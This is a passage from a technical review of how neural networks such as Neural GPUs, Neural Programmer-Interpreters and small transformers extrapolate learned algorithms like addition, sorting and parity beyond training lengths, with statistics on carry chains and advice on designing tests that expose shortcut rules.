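| Task and length | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits (longest in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
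| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits (longest in training) | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 25 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 200 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2000 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |

All three networks added perfectly within the training range and differed only on longer inputs. The LSTM never learned to multiply even at the training lengths, so its zero scores on longer multiplication problems are not evidence about extrapolation.

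Kaiser and Sutskever found no error at any length they tried, though technical limits prevented tests much above 2000 bits. The Neural GPU also learned to copy, reverse and duplicate sequences and to sort bits, without errors at lengths up to 4001 symbols. Decimal numbers were harder. A larger version could learn the other tasks in decimal but not long multiplication.

### The best of 729 runs

Each Neural GPU result came from a search over 729 training runs, with three values for each of six settings and a different seed each time. Many networks worked on 40-bit or even 200-bit numbers, but usually only a few worked without error at 2000 bits. The 100% score is for the best network in the search.

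The other scores were also the best of many runs. The LSTM with attention used the same training techniques as the Neural GPU, but the stack network used its original training code in all 729 runs, so only the seed varied. Its score of 0% at 200 bits therefore shows what the published version could do, and better training settings might have raised the score.

Choosing the best run can also produce a success by chance. Suppose that no run learns the algorithm, but each has a 1% chance of ending with a heuristic that solves the random test sums. A single run would be unlikely to pass, but the chance that at least one of 729 runs passes is over 99.9%.

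Luck is less of a concern with sums this long. A network that gets each bit wrong once in a thousand times, independently, would get only about 14% of 2000-bit sums completely right, so it would be very unlikely to pass a test of many sums. But random sums would not reveal a rule that fails only on rare inputs, such as the long carry chains on which Price and colleagues later found that Neural GPUs fail.

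Kaiser and Sutskever also averaged the outputs of five networks and found that these groups almost always generalized perfectly on the binary tasks. This suggests that the networks in a group tended to make different errors. If they had all followed the same wrong rule, averaging would have preserved its mistakes.

Price and colleagues judged each version of the Neural GPU by the share of its runs that passed their 99% test, using about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks. With 24 filters (the numbers held in each cell), 70% of runs passed on the training data and 41% on the longer inputs. With 256 filters, every run passed on the training data but only 53% passed on the longer inputs, so almost half of the larger networks fitted the training range without extrapolating.

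Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried to make the Neural GPU succeed more reliably. They added gates that copy values from the left or right neighbour, which helps bring together digits from the two ends of the input. They also replaced the smooth squashing functions with piecewise-linear versions, which reach their limits exactly, and added a penalty to keep units from getting stuck at those limits. Their network learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps instead of 30,000.

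When Freivalds and Liepins kept the smooth functions, the networks still fitted the training data easily but did poorly on 200-bit numbers. Price and colleagues described an earlier cutoff in the Neural GPU as an attempt to make its values more "digital". Rounding in the stack network and sharpening in the Neural Turing Machine had a similar purpose. Small errors at each step may not matter over 41 rounds but can ruin the result over 4001.

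Freivalds and Liepins trained five networks to multiply numbers with up to 20 bits, and all five came close to 100% accuracy on 200-bit multiplication. At 2000 bits, all five exceeded 90% but only two exceeded 99%, although they claim in their introduction that all the trained networks generalize to inputs 100 times longer with less than 1% error. These scores count correct bits, so a network can score over 99% and still get many products wrong. The best of the five got 19 of 1,024 products wrong at 2000 bits, an exact-match score of about 98%.

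Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes even on training examples. Freivalds and Liepins concluded that the networks had not yet inferred a true algorithm, which would have to work at any length without error. They got decimal multiplication to work by writing each decimal digit as four bits. After training on 5-digit numbers, two of five networks had less than 1% error on 50-digit numbers.

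### Training on the steps as well as the answers

All of these networks learned from inputs and correct outputs. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, instead trained a network on execution traces, complete records of the steps in a procedure. Their network, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, uses movable pointers to work on a scratch pad outside the network. For addition, the pad has rows for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, each with its own pointer.

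At every step, an LSTM receives the symbols under the pointers and the name of the current program. It outputs which program to call next and whether to stop. The program ADD, for example, calls ADD1 to add one column and LSHIFT to move the pointers one column left. When one program calls another, the system saves the caller's state on a stack and starts the new program with a blank state.

Reed and de Freitas trained a network to add using 32 examples for problem lengths of 1 to 20 digits, and it added correctly at every length they tried, up to 3000 digits. The scratch pad partly explains this result. The network receives only the few symbols under its pointers, so a column in a 3000-digit sum gives it the same kind of input as a column in a 20-digit sum.

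The comparison networks support this explanation. Reed and de Freitas gave an ordinary LSTM the same sums with both numbers reversed and aligned, so it received both digits of each column together and could write the answer digit immediately. Trained on twice as many examples, it generalized to just over 2000 digits. A similar LSTM that had to read both numbers before writing anything barely got beyond 5 digits. Most of the difference came from how the input was presented.

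Reed and de Freitas trained the network on bubble sort, which sweeps through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. The training data contained 1,216 traces for lists of 2 to 20 single-digit numbers. The network could sort lists of up to about 60 numbers, while an ordinary LSTM failed beyond 25. On longer lists, the network had the right operations but could not repeat them reliably for long enough, so the pointers moved the wrong number of steps during a sweep.

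### Proving that a network works at every length

Cai and colleagues removed the need for these long repetitions. They kept the design of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter but rewrote its training traces so that programs called themselves recursively. In the original trace for addition, ADD handles all the columns in one loop, and the LSTM's state changes throughout. In the recursive trace, ADD handles one column, moves the pointers and calls ADD again. Each new call starts with a blank state, so it doesn't depend on how many columns came before.

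This makes a proof possible. A recursive procedure consists of base cases, which it answers directly, and rules that reduce every other case to a smaller one. For addition, the base case is when no digits remain, and the reduction rule is to write the correct digit and carry for the current column and then add the remaining columns. What the network does in one call depends only on the few symbols it can read. These have finitely many combinations, essentially the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, plus the cases where a number has no digits left.

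Researchers can therefore run the trained network on every combination and check each step. If it stops correctly when no digits remain, it is right for zero columns. If it also handles every possible column correctly and passes the rest to a fresh call, then it is right for $k+1$ columns whenever it is right for $k$. By induction, it is right for any number of columns. Cai and colleagues applied this approach to addition, bubble sort, topological sort (ordering items so that each comes after those it depends on) and quicksort, and reported 100% accuracy on all valid inputs after training on very few examples.

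The proof covers a particular set of trained weights together with the software around them. That software has to move the pointers exactly, keep the saved states and provide enough scratch-pad space. In bubble sort, the software also counts the sweeps for the network and signals when their number equals the length of the list. The set of checks is small partly because the lists contain only the digits 0 to 9. The proof does not show that training will always succeed, and each newly trained network needs its own check.

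The method also needs much more supervision than the other systems, because someone who already knows a recursive algorithm has to write out the steps that the network learns to carry out. Cai and colleagues hoped to reduce this supervision in later work. A Neural GPU has to learn a procedure from answers alone, which is a harder test of learning, but its users cannot easily verify the result. Its cells hold continuous values that influence one another over thousands of rounds, so there is no obvious finite list of situations to check. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), a review of the field, argues that a network made only of mathematical transformations of its input cannot call itself.

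## Why long random inputs can miss the hard cases

The Neural GPU's score of 100% on random 2000-bit sums seems to leave little room for a heuristic. How much room it leaves depends on the heuristic's coverage, which for a task $f$, a heuristic $h$ and a distribution $D$ of test inputs is

$$\text{coverage}(h, D) = P_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) = f(x)\big]$$

A longer test changes only $D$. This can sharply lower the coverage of one heuristic, such as the rule that looks one column ahead for carries, while barely affecting another. A rule that checks 20 columns does almost as well on 2000-bit sums as on short ones, because carries in random sums rarely travel that far.

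### How far a carry travels in a random sum

In binary addition, a column with two 1s always produces a carry, and a column with two 0s never does. A column with one 1 and one 0 passes on whatever comes in. Izsak and Pippenger (2008), in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, count a chain as one column that produces a carry plus the columns to its left that pass it on. With random bits, a column produces a carry with probability 1/4 and passes one on with probability 1/2. A chain of at least $k$ columns therefore starts at a given place with probability

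$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1} = \frac{1}{2^{k+1}}$$

Each extra column in a carry chain halves its chance of occurring, while each extra bit in the numbers adds only one more place where a chain can start. The longest chain in a sum of two random $n$-bit numbers therefore grows very slowly with $n$, averaging about $\log_2 n - 0.67$. Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann showed in 1946 that the average is at most $\log_2 n + 1$. They were designing an electronic computer, and the longest chain determines how long some adding circuits take.

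The longest carry chain averages about 3.6 columns in random sums of 20-bit numbers and about 10.3 in random sums of 2000-bit numbers. The Neural GPU was trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, whose sums can contain chains of up to 20 columns, so a typical 2000-bit sum has no chain longer than the training range allows. Only about 0.05% of random 2000-bit sums contain a chain of more than 20 columns. Price and colleagues use a simpler estimate, in which a bit has to be carried $k$ times with probability $2^{-k}$, which puts the share at no more than about 0.2%.

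A test of 1,000 random 2000-bit sums has about a 62% chance of including no carry that passes through 20 or more columns in a row. Random numbers would have to be about 1.7 million bits long for the longest such chain in a sum to average 20 columns. A 21-bit number is long enough if it is chosen deliberately. Adding 1 to a number made of twenty-one 1s creates a carry in the first column that passes through the other 20.

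Long chains are also rare in the training data. Kaiser and Sutskever trained on 10,000 random sums at each length. At 20 bits, about 24 of these would contain a chain of 11 or more columns, and only about one would contain a chain of 15 or more. A network that drops a carry after 15 columns would make almost no mistakes in training.

Decimal chains are shorter still, because only one in ten digit pairs adds to 9 and so passes a carry on. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that 99.8% of random 50-digit sums have no chain longer than four columns. A rule that checks the four columns to the right of each digit, and assumes no carry if each of them adds to 9, gets about 99.6% of random 100-digit sums completely right. A score above 99% on such sums is therefore not enough to tell this rule from addition.

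### Neural GPUs on long carries

Price and colleagues took Neural GPUs that got over 99% of long random sums right and tested them on sums with long carries. The networks that added binary numbers typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 steps.

They then added sums with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel more than 20 places. Retraining raised the networks' limit only to that length. They usually answered correctly when a carry travelled 20 places but not when it travelled 30.

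Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition with different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, that length was 7 to 9 digits. For almost all the rest, 5.5% of the total, it was at least 33 digits. For 1% it was at least 52, and the best network reached 112.

Price and colleagues thought that the limits of the better networks roughly followed a power law, in which the share of networks that reach a given length falls as a fixed power of that length. They estimated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs. A power law through the three points they report gives a figure nearer two million, still far too many runs to be a practical way of finding an adder.

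A network trained to multiply had a similar weakness. It had under 1% error on random 100-digit decimal numbers but failed much more often on very symmetric numbers. It also failed more often on pairs whose product is $10^{100}$ or $10^{100} - 1$, which Price and colleagues used to test long carries.

Some failures involved no carrying. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but gave a wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2, although it got 3 times 3 right with the same padding. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when the digits were padded in this way. Random 100-digit numbers practically never start with 99 zeros, so the random test did not reveal these failures either.

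Different networks failed on different padded products, so these errors may be accidents of particular training runs. Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks would remove them. But all the networks failed on long carries. An error that appears with nearly every seed probably comes from something the runs have in common, such as training data with almost no long carries.

### Could this be an ordinary finite limit?

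One could argue that the Neural GPUs had learned addition but could execute it only up to 7 to 9 digits, just as a person who can add makes mistakes on long sums.

All 1,121 networks were trained on the same task and differed only in their seeds, yet about 60 of them carried across at least 33 digits. The architecture and the precision of the arithmetic therefore don't impose a limit of 9 digits. The number of rounds doesn't either, because it grows with the input.

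Random errors don't explain the early failures either. In a random 100-digit sum, about five columns receive a carry and pass it on. If a network gets 99% of such sums right, it can get at most about 0.2% of these columns wrong. Carrying through nine columns in a row would then fail about 2% of the time, but the networks in the larger group failed half the time at 7 to 9 digits.

Most of the networks' limits fall between 7 and 9, and very few fall between 9 and 33. If every network ran the column procedure with a different degree of precision, we might expect the limits to spread over a continuous range. Random training examples also run out at about the lower limit, because a carry passes through seven columns in only about one in 1.7 million random 20-digit sums. This suggests that most of the networks learned to check only as many columns as their training examples required.

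The objection is stronger for the 5.5%. These networks carried further than any 20-digit training sum could require, so they extrapolated in carry length as well as number length. Their limits are scattered from 33 to 112, which could happen if small errors accumulated during a correct procedure. Rounding the network's values at each step could test this explanation, as it did for Joulin and Mikolov's stack network, but Price and colleagues don't report doing this.

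Networks from both groups should pass the usual test on random sums almost every time, so passing is only weak evidence of which group a network belongs to. A decimal network that passes still has only about a 5.5% chance of belonging to the group that can carry across 33 or more digits.

### Finding the quantity to vary

Designing a test that could distinguish these groups starts with working out what quantity the algorithm must track or compare to get the right answer, and at what size of that quantity a simpler rule would fail. For addition, the quantity is the length of the carry chain. For checking that brackets match, it is the nesting depth, which is the number of brackets open at once. For sorting, it is the gap between neighbouring values, since a network that represents numbers imprecisely will confuse the closest ones first.

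These quantities change at very different rates as random inputs get longer. The maximum nesting depth of a random string of $n$ matched pairs of brackets averages about $\sqrt{\pi n} - 1.5$. If we draw $n$ numbers uniformly at random from a continuous range, the smallest gap between neighbours averages $1/(n^2 - 1)$ of that range.

| Task | Difficult quantity | Random input with $n = 20$ | Random input with $n = 2000$ |
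|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $n$-bit numbers | Longest carry chain | 3.6 columns | 10.3 columns |
| Matching $n$ pairs of brackets | Greatest nesting depth | about 6 | about 78 |
| Sorting $n$ numbers | Smallest gap, as a share of the range | 1/400 | 1/4,000,000 |

Longer random strings of brackets are therefore a much harder test of memory than longer random sums. Sorting has the opposite problem to addition, because the numbers in a longer random list are also closer together. If a network fails on a longer list, the cause could be the length or the smaller gaps. Testing lists of the same length with different gaps, and lists of different lengths with the same smallest gap, would separate the two causes.

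Long random sums are still useful for finding occasional mistakes. In a 100-digit sum, about 19 columns have a total of 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. Bie and colleagues found that language models often carry wrongly in these borderline cases. The number of such columns grows in proportion to the length of the sum, whereas the longest carry chain hardly changes.

### Varying difficulty at a fixed length

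In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) kept both numbers at 32 digits and varied only the carry chain. They studied masked diffusion models, which start with every answer digit hidden and can fill in the digits in any order. They compared the usual method, which first fills in the digit the model is most confident about, with filling in the digits from the units upwards.

Kim and No trained small two-layer transformers on 20,000 random sums and tested them on 10,000 more, plus 500 sums for each minimum chain length. Besides the standard training method, they tried two that favour the model's confident predictions. PAPL puts extra weight on digits to which the model already gives a high probability, and PUMA trains on partly completed answers in which the most confident digits are filled in first. The table gives exact-match scores when the model fills in its most confident digits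 first. Kim and No's chain lengths count only the columns that pass on a carry.

| Test sums (32 digits) | Standard training | PAPL | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sums | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chain of at least 4 | 99.8% | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Chain of at least 12 | 99.6% | 61.8% | 86.4% |
| Chain of at least 20 | 98.4% | 46.2% | 82.6% |
| Chain of at least 28 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 90.8% |

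All three models perform the same on ordinary sums, but one fails on almost every sum with a very long chain. The 20,000 training sums very probably contained no chain longer than six, so longer chains test extrapolation even though the numbers have the same length as in training.

The order of filling in the digits also matters. Models with standard or PUMA training got every sum right at every chain length when they worked from the units upwards. In this order, the model can work out each carry from the previous column alone. If the two digits there add to 9 and the answer digit is 0, a carry came into that column and passed to the next. Chain length therefore measures difficulty for a model that has to settle a carry before it has the lower digits, but not for one that works from the right. PAPL's model still scored only 3.0% on the longest chains in this order, so the order was not its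 only problem.

Kim and No also identified the rule behind PUMA's errors, which a test that reported only accuracy could not have shown. In 751 cases, the model filled in the digit just above a chain before any digit in the chain. It always assumed an incoming carry if that column's digits added to 10 or more, and no carry if they added to 8 or less. This guess was right in 441 cases and wrong in the other 310.

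The same approach works for other tasks. Kim and No trained models to mark the path through mazes and grouped the test mazes by their longest corridor, the longest stretch of the path without a branch. As the minimum length of this corridor rose from 4 cells to 60, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 93.0% with standard training and from 90.3% to 56.0% with PAPL. All the mazes were on a grid of the same size, so input length cannot explain the drop.

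Recent studies of brackets also separate structure from length. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets the maximum nesting depth to 4, 8 or no limit, independently of the number of bracket pairs. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) trains on bracket strings of up to 40 tokens with a depth of at most 5, and tests random strings of up to 2,560 tokens. It separately scores strings that begin with a random run of opening brackets and then repeatedly open and close a single bracket. The network has to remember the first brackets throughout this repetition, which random strings rarely require. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on validation strings for every model, then tests pairs of correct and altered strings by the distance between the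 altered brackets.

### Shortcuts in the difficult cases

Even a test of hard cases can allow shortcuts. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three training stages of Olmo-3, an openly available language model, on 2-, 4- and 6-digit sums. The sums in which a carry passed through every column were the easiest, with 96.8% to 100% correct. The hardest, with 65.6% to 73.8% correct, had digits that suggest carrying but no long chain of carries.

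A likely explanation is that the longest chains often look alike. The sum 9999 + 1 has a carry through every column, but a model can answer it by learning that a row of nines plus 1 gives a 1 followed by zeros. This sum was also the only 4-digit test sum that Dalton found in the public data from the model's later training. To avoid this, a test should use chains made of varied pairs, such as 4 + 5 and 7 + 2, that start at different places in the number. Half of the chains should receive no carry, because otherwise a model that always carries through pairs adding up to 9 would get them all right.

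A test can also have many carries in a row without having a single carry that travels far. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers on sums of numbers up to 999 and built a "hard carry" test in which every column carries as much as possible. For two numbers, this includes 999 + 999, where each column adds to at least 10 without a carry from the column to its right. In about 70% of all two-number sums that fit this description, checking one column to the right is enough to find every carry. The models remained generally accurate on this test, but this is little evidence about how they handle long chains.

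Bracket tests have a related problem. If a model has to say whether a string is correctly nested, the researcher must also supply incorrect strings, and these may be easy to spot, for example because they have more opening than closing brackets. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* avoids this by asking the model for all the symbols that could legally come next at each position. The overall count isn't enough to answer this, because the model has to know which bracket was opened last.

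For multiplication, it is less clear what to vary, because a column can carry more than 1. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of language models, grouped products by the number of columns that produce a carry. Accuracy fell as this number rose, except at one problem size, which had too few carry-free problems to judge. This shows that carrying affects accuracy, but not how far the models can follow a carry, because the count doesn't measure how far a carry travels.

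### Reading accuracy by difficulty

Plotting accuracy against the difficult quantity helps to distinguish explanations for a model's errors. A rule that checks a fixed number of columns should do well up to that number and then fail abruptly, as most of the decimal Neural GPUs did. Independent errors should produce a gradual decline.

Accuracy can also fall once and then stay level. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least two carries in a row, but that longer runs made no further difference. PUMA's scores also stayed between 82.6% and 90.8% for every minimum chain length. A model that guesses the carry from a single column would produce this pattern, because its guess is just as likely to be right above a chain of 28 as above a chain of 4.

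## Different solutions that agree at the training lengths

Two networks with the same architecture, the same training data and perfect scores at the training lengths can still solve the task in different ways. For example, most of the decimal Neural GPUs lost carries after 7 to 9 digits, while a few carried across 33 or more. In small transformers, researchers have also traced such differences to the networks' internal workings.

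### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of $K$ different whole numbers between 1 and $N$. The network reads the list and a separator, then writes the numbers from smallest to largest. Given 40, 12, 95 and 41, it should write 12, 40, 41, 95. After writing 40, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 40. One attention layer is enough for this in principle, but the networks had two, each with a single attention head (one set of queries, keys and values).

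All training lists had 16 numbers. The tests covered every length from 2 to $N$, the length at which a list contains every possible number. The networks had no position encoding, so untrained position vectors can't explain a failure on longer lists. Every run used the same order of training data, and only the initial weights differed. The networks reached 100% accuracy on lists of 16 early on, and training then continued until almost no error remained to correct.

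The researchers next ablated (switched off) the second attention layer in each trained network and checked whether the network could still sort. Almost every network either still sorted every list or sorted almost none. Gatmiry and colleagues call the first kind single-stage solutions and the second kind two-stage solutions. Switching off the first attention layer made every network fail.

On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the accuracy of the single-stage networks fell.

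Small differences in the initial weights can determine which of the two solutions a network learns. With numbers from 1 to 128 and initial weights of the same typical size in both layers (0.01), 26 of 100 seeds led to a two-stage network. Increasing the size to 0.013 in the second layer made all the networks two-stage, while increasing it to 0.012 in the first layer left no two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task alone, little error remains for training to reduce by changing the second.

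### Why longer lists separate the two solutions

In a single-stage network, the attention at the current number gives most weight to the next number but also some weight to others slightly above it. The rest of the network then has to pick out the right number from this blend of candidates. On lists of 16, an average of 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the weight, compared with 8.7 on lists of 128. In the two-stage networks, the figures for the first layer were about 1.5 and 3.1.

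Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer of a two-stage network gives the second a rough upper limit for the next number, so that the second has a smaller range to search. To test this, they set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to a larger number that they chose. The number the second layer attended to most usually lay between 250 and the chosen number, and it rose with the chosen number until it levelled off at about 300. When the next number is very close, the first layer often finds it without the second. For gaps of 1, most two-stage networks kept 100% accuracy without their second attention layer.

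The numbers in longer random lists lie closer together, which makes gaps of 1 more common. There are $N-1$ pairs of neighbouring values, and both members of a given pair are in the list with probability $K(K-1)/(N(N-1))$. A sorted list has $K-1$ gaps, so the average share of gaps equal to 1 is

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\cdot (N-1)\cdot\frac{K(K-1)}{N(N-1)} = \frac{K}{N}$$

With 512 possible values, this is about 3% for 16 numbers and 50% for 256.

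| Numbers in the list ($N = 512$) | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Average gap | Average number of groups of four consecutive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1% | 30.2 | 0.0003 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 7.9 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 25% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 256 | 50% | 2.0 | 31 |

About 38% of random lists of 16 from this range contain at least one pair of consecutive numbers, so training corrects a network that can't handle a single gap of 1. Only about one training list in 3,000 contains four consecutive numbers, whereas a list of 256 contains about 31 such groups, counting overlaps. The rarity of these groups in training fits the finding that single-stage networks fail on lists made entirely of consecutive numbers.

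Single-stage networks make errors on lists of closely spaced numbers even at the training length. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256, the single-stage ones got 89% of positions right on fully consecutive lists of 32, and the two-stage ones got every position right. Such a list comes up about once in $10^{39}$ training lists. Longer random lists therefore expose the weakness only because they contain more stretches of closely spaced numbers.

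Two-stage networks usually handle larger gaps than single-stage ones, but every network fails abruptly once the gaps exceed some size. Longer lists have smaller gaps, so these failures are less likely to show up as the test length increases. A network that sorts random lists of every length from 16 upwards could still fail on a short list with one very large gap.

The longest test is also easier than it looks, because the list contains every number from 1 to $N$. The answer is always 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a rule that adds 1 to the current number gets it right. At half that length, the rule would get about half the steps wrong. The strong results at intermediate lengths are therefore better evidence that two-stage networks sort.

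It is less clear that the single-stage networks lack the algorithm. Both kinds of network repeatedly look for the next larger number, so at a more abstract level they may follow the same procedure and differ in how precisely attention can pick out one number among many. In support of this, all the networks with two heads per layer in one comparison were single-stage, and all of them extrapolated. Even one-layer networks extrapolated if they had two heads. The failure therefore came from combining a single stage with a single head, and "only heuristics" would describe it poorly.

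The two-stage solution doesn't guarantee successful extrapolation either. Among two-stage networks trained on lists shorter than 16, extrapolation varied from seed to seed and was never perfect.

### When the simpler solution extrapolates better

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, and expect those solutions to extrapolate better. Sorting goes against the second expectation if we measure simplicity by the number of attention layers a network needs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design on two related tasks and got different results.

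In the first, the network had to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some seeds again produced single-stage networks and others two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

The researchers explain the reversal by the inputs on which each kind fails. Two-stage networks get worse when many numbers lie close to the minimum, while single-stage networks have more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats could cause trouble because softmax adds up the weight of all the copies. If the minimum has score $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the next smallest number each have score $a_2$, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

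$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

Both kinds of difficult input become more common in longer lists, but numbers close to the minimum matter more. A random list of 256 has on average about one other number within 16 of the minimum, compared with 0.06 in a list of 16. The second smallest value has a duplicate in only about 6% of lists of 256. These figures support the explanation, although Gatmiry and colleagues present the part about repeats as a hypothesis.

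The second task was to make change with a greedy rule, which always subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 7, 20 and 50 and a target of 64, the network should write the remainders 14, 7 and 0. Training used sets of 8 coins and the tests used larger sets. As in sorting, networks that relied more on their second attention layer tended to extrapolate better, but the correlation was weaker and many networks fell between the two extremes.

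The first expectation, that training finds the simplest solution, also fails in some settings. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 sorting networks with four layers and equal initial weight sizes, and none ended up needing only the first layer. When they reduced the initial weights of the later layers, 14 of the 50 networks did. These 14 extrapolated poorly, while every network that used at least two layers extrapolated well.

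The size of the network and the range of numbers also affected which solution the networks learned. With numbers up to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, while with numbers up to 512 most were two-stage. Making the vectors inside the network longer reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100% to zero. The researchers suggest that networks learn to use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity.

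Counting layers therefore doesn't predict which solution will extrapolate. A better guide is which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common outside the training range. A preference for simple solutions would help only if the simple ones failed on inputs that stay rare.

### Counting instead of stepping

Sorting networks of both kinds seem to look for the next number. On other tasks, a transformer can be right throughout the training range with a method quite unlike the usual step-by-step procedure. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that change state with each symbol they read:

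$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after symbol $\sigma_t$, and $\delta$ is the rule for changing state. For example, the state of a parity automaton records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, so each new 1 flips it. A recurrent network can apply such a rule once per symbol, but a transformer with a few layers can't do this for 100 symbols in a single pass.

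Liu and colleagues proved that a network can find the answer without processing the symbols one at a time. It can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols, then of neighbouring pairs, and so on, doubling the stretch covered each round, so 100 symbols need seven rounds. Parity needs only one layer, because attention can add up the 1s over the whole input and the small network after it can decide whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. These shortcuts give the correct answer, unlike the one in Geirhos and colleagues' picture classifier.

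Transformers with up to 16 layers learned to simulate all 19 automata in the study on sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted over 99% of the states correctly on new sequences of that length.

To test extrapolation on parity, Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. These sequences contain 20 ones on average, and only about one in 3,000 has more than 30. The researchers then tested the networks on sequences of the same length with different shares of ones. The transformers got worse as the number of ones moved away from the totals common in training, while an LSTM remained perfect. We would expect this from a network that counts the ones and has learned whether a total is odd or even only for familiar totals.

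The network's accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than 40 bits, while the LSTM was still perfect at 128 bits. A random sequence of 128 bits has about 64 ones, which is more than 40 bits can contain. Position numbers that were absent from training also contributed to the failure. Shifting the positions at random, so that training covered all the position numbers used in the test, improved the results but didn't make them perfect.

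Counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd computes parity correctly at every length. The network had apparently not learned the second step for totals that were rare or absent in training. This is like doing column addition with entries missing from the addition table. The failure shows that the current weights don't implement a general algorithm, but the network has learned more than surface patterns.

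Liu and colleagues also pushed transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write each state into a scratchpad before moving on to the next symbol, and by biasing their attention towards recent tokens. These networks stayed accurate on longer sequences. The scratchpad alone didn't help there, probably because the network could ignore the written states and keep counting.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

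Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that networks learned two different solutions to the same task. The network reads a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give their order after each one. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

Some of the trained networks appeared to combine neighbouring rearrangements, then neighbouring pairs, as in the first kind of shortcut. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Other networks first worked out whether the whole series amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, known as its parity, which depends only on how many of the rearrangements are odd. With three objects, knowing the parity narrows the six possible orders to three. These networks then identified the correct order by combining rearrangements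 in pairs. The order of the training data alone could determine which solution a network learned.

To find evidence for these two solutions, Li and colleagues copied internal vectors from a network's run on one input into its run on another and recorded when the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the parity from each layer. They caution that the results are consistent with the two algorithms but don't prove that the networks follow them exactly.

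Both kinds of network had essentially perfect accuracy up to a length close to the training length of 100, and then accuracy dropped steeply. The associative networks tended to stay accurate to somewhat greater lengths. In the networks that used parity, the parity of the answer stayed correct to a greater length than the full order of the objects, while in the associative networks both failed at the same length. Errors beyond the training range can therefore show which solution a network has learned, even if neither solution extrapolates far.

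In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, Li and colleagues trained five networks in stages on the first 10, 25, 50 and then 100 rearrangements. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 rearrangements. On 50, the two that later used the associative algorithm were still accurate, but the three that later used parity were not.

In the study, GPT-2 networks split about evenly between the two solutions, while Pythia networks tended towards the associative algorithm if they had first trained on text and towards parity if they had not. Li and colleagues sorted the networks by how they extrapolated early in training, so these counts aren't separate evidence that one solution extrapolates better.

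### Reporting results over many seeds

Copies of a network can also differ on tasks that aren't algorithmic. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

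In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured such variation for addition. They trained transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, written in reverse and with marks to help the network match the digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. The clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the network's largest error on any symbol of the answer. The split therefore doesn't come only from counting an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure.

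An average hides such a split. If 30% of networks score 100% on long inputs and the rest score 0%, the average is 30%, but no network scores near that. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, while the most common score jumped suddenly. Someone who trained one network at each size could easily conclude that extrapolation appears at a fixed size. As networks grew, the average score on a counting task fell over some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded, although the average among successful runs didn't fall.

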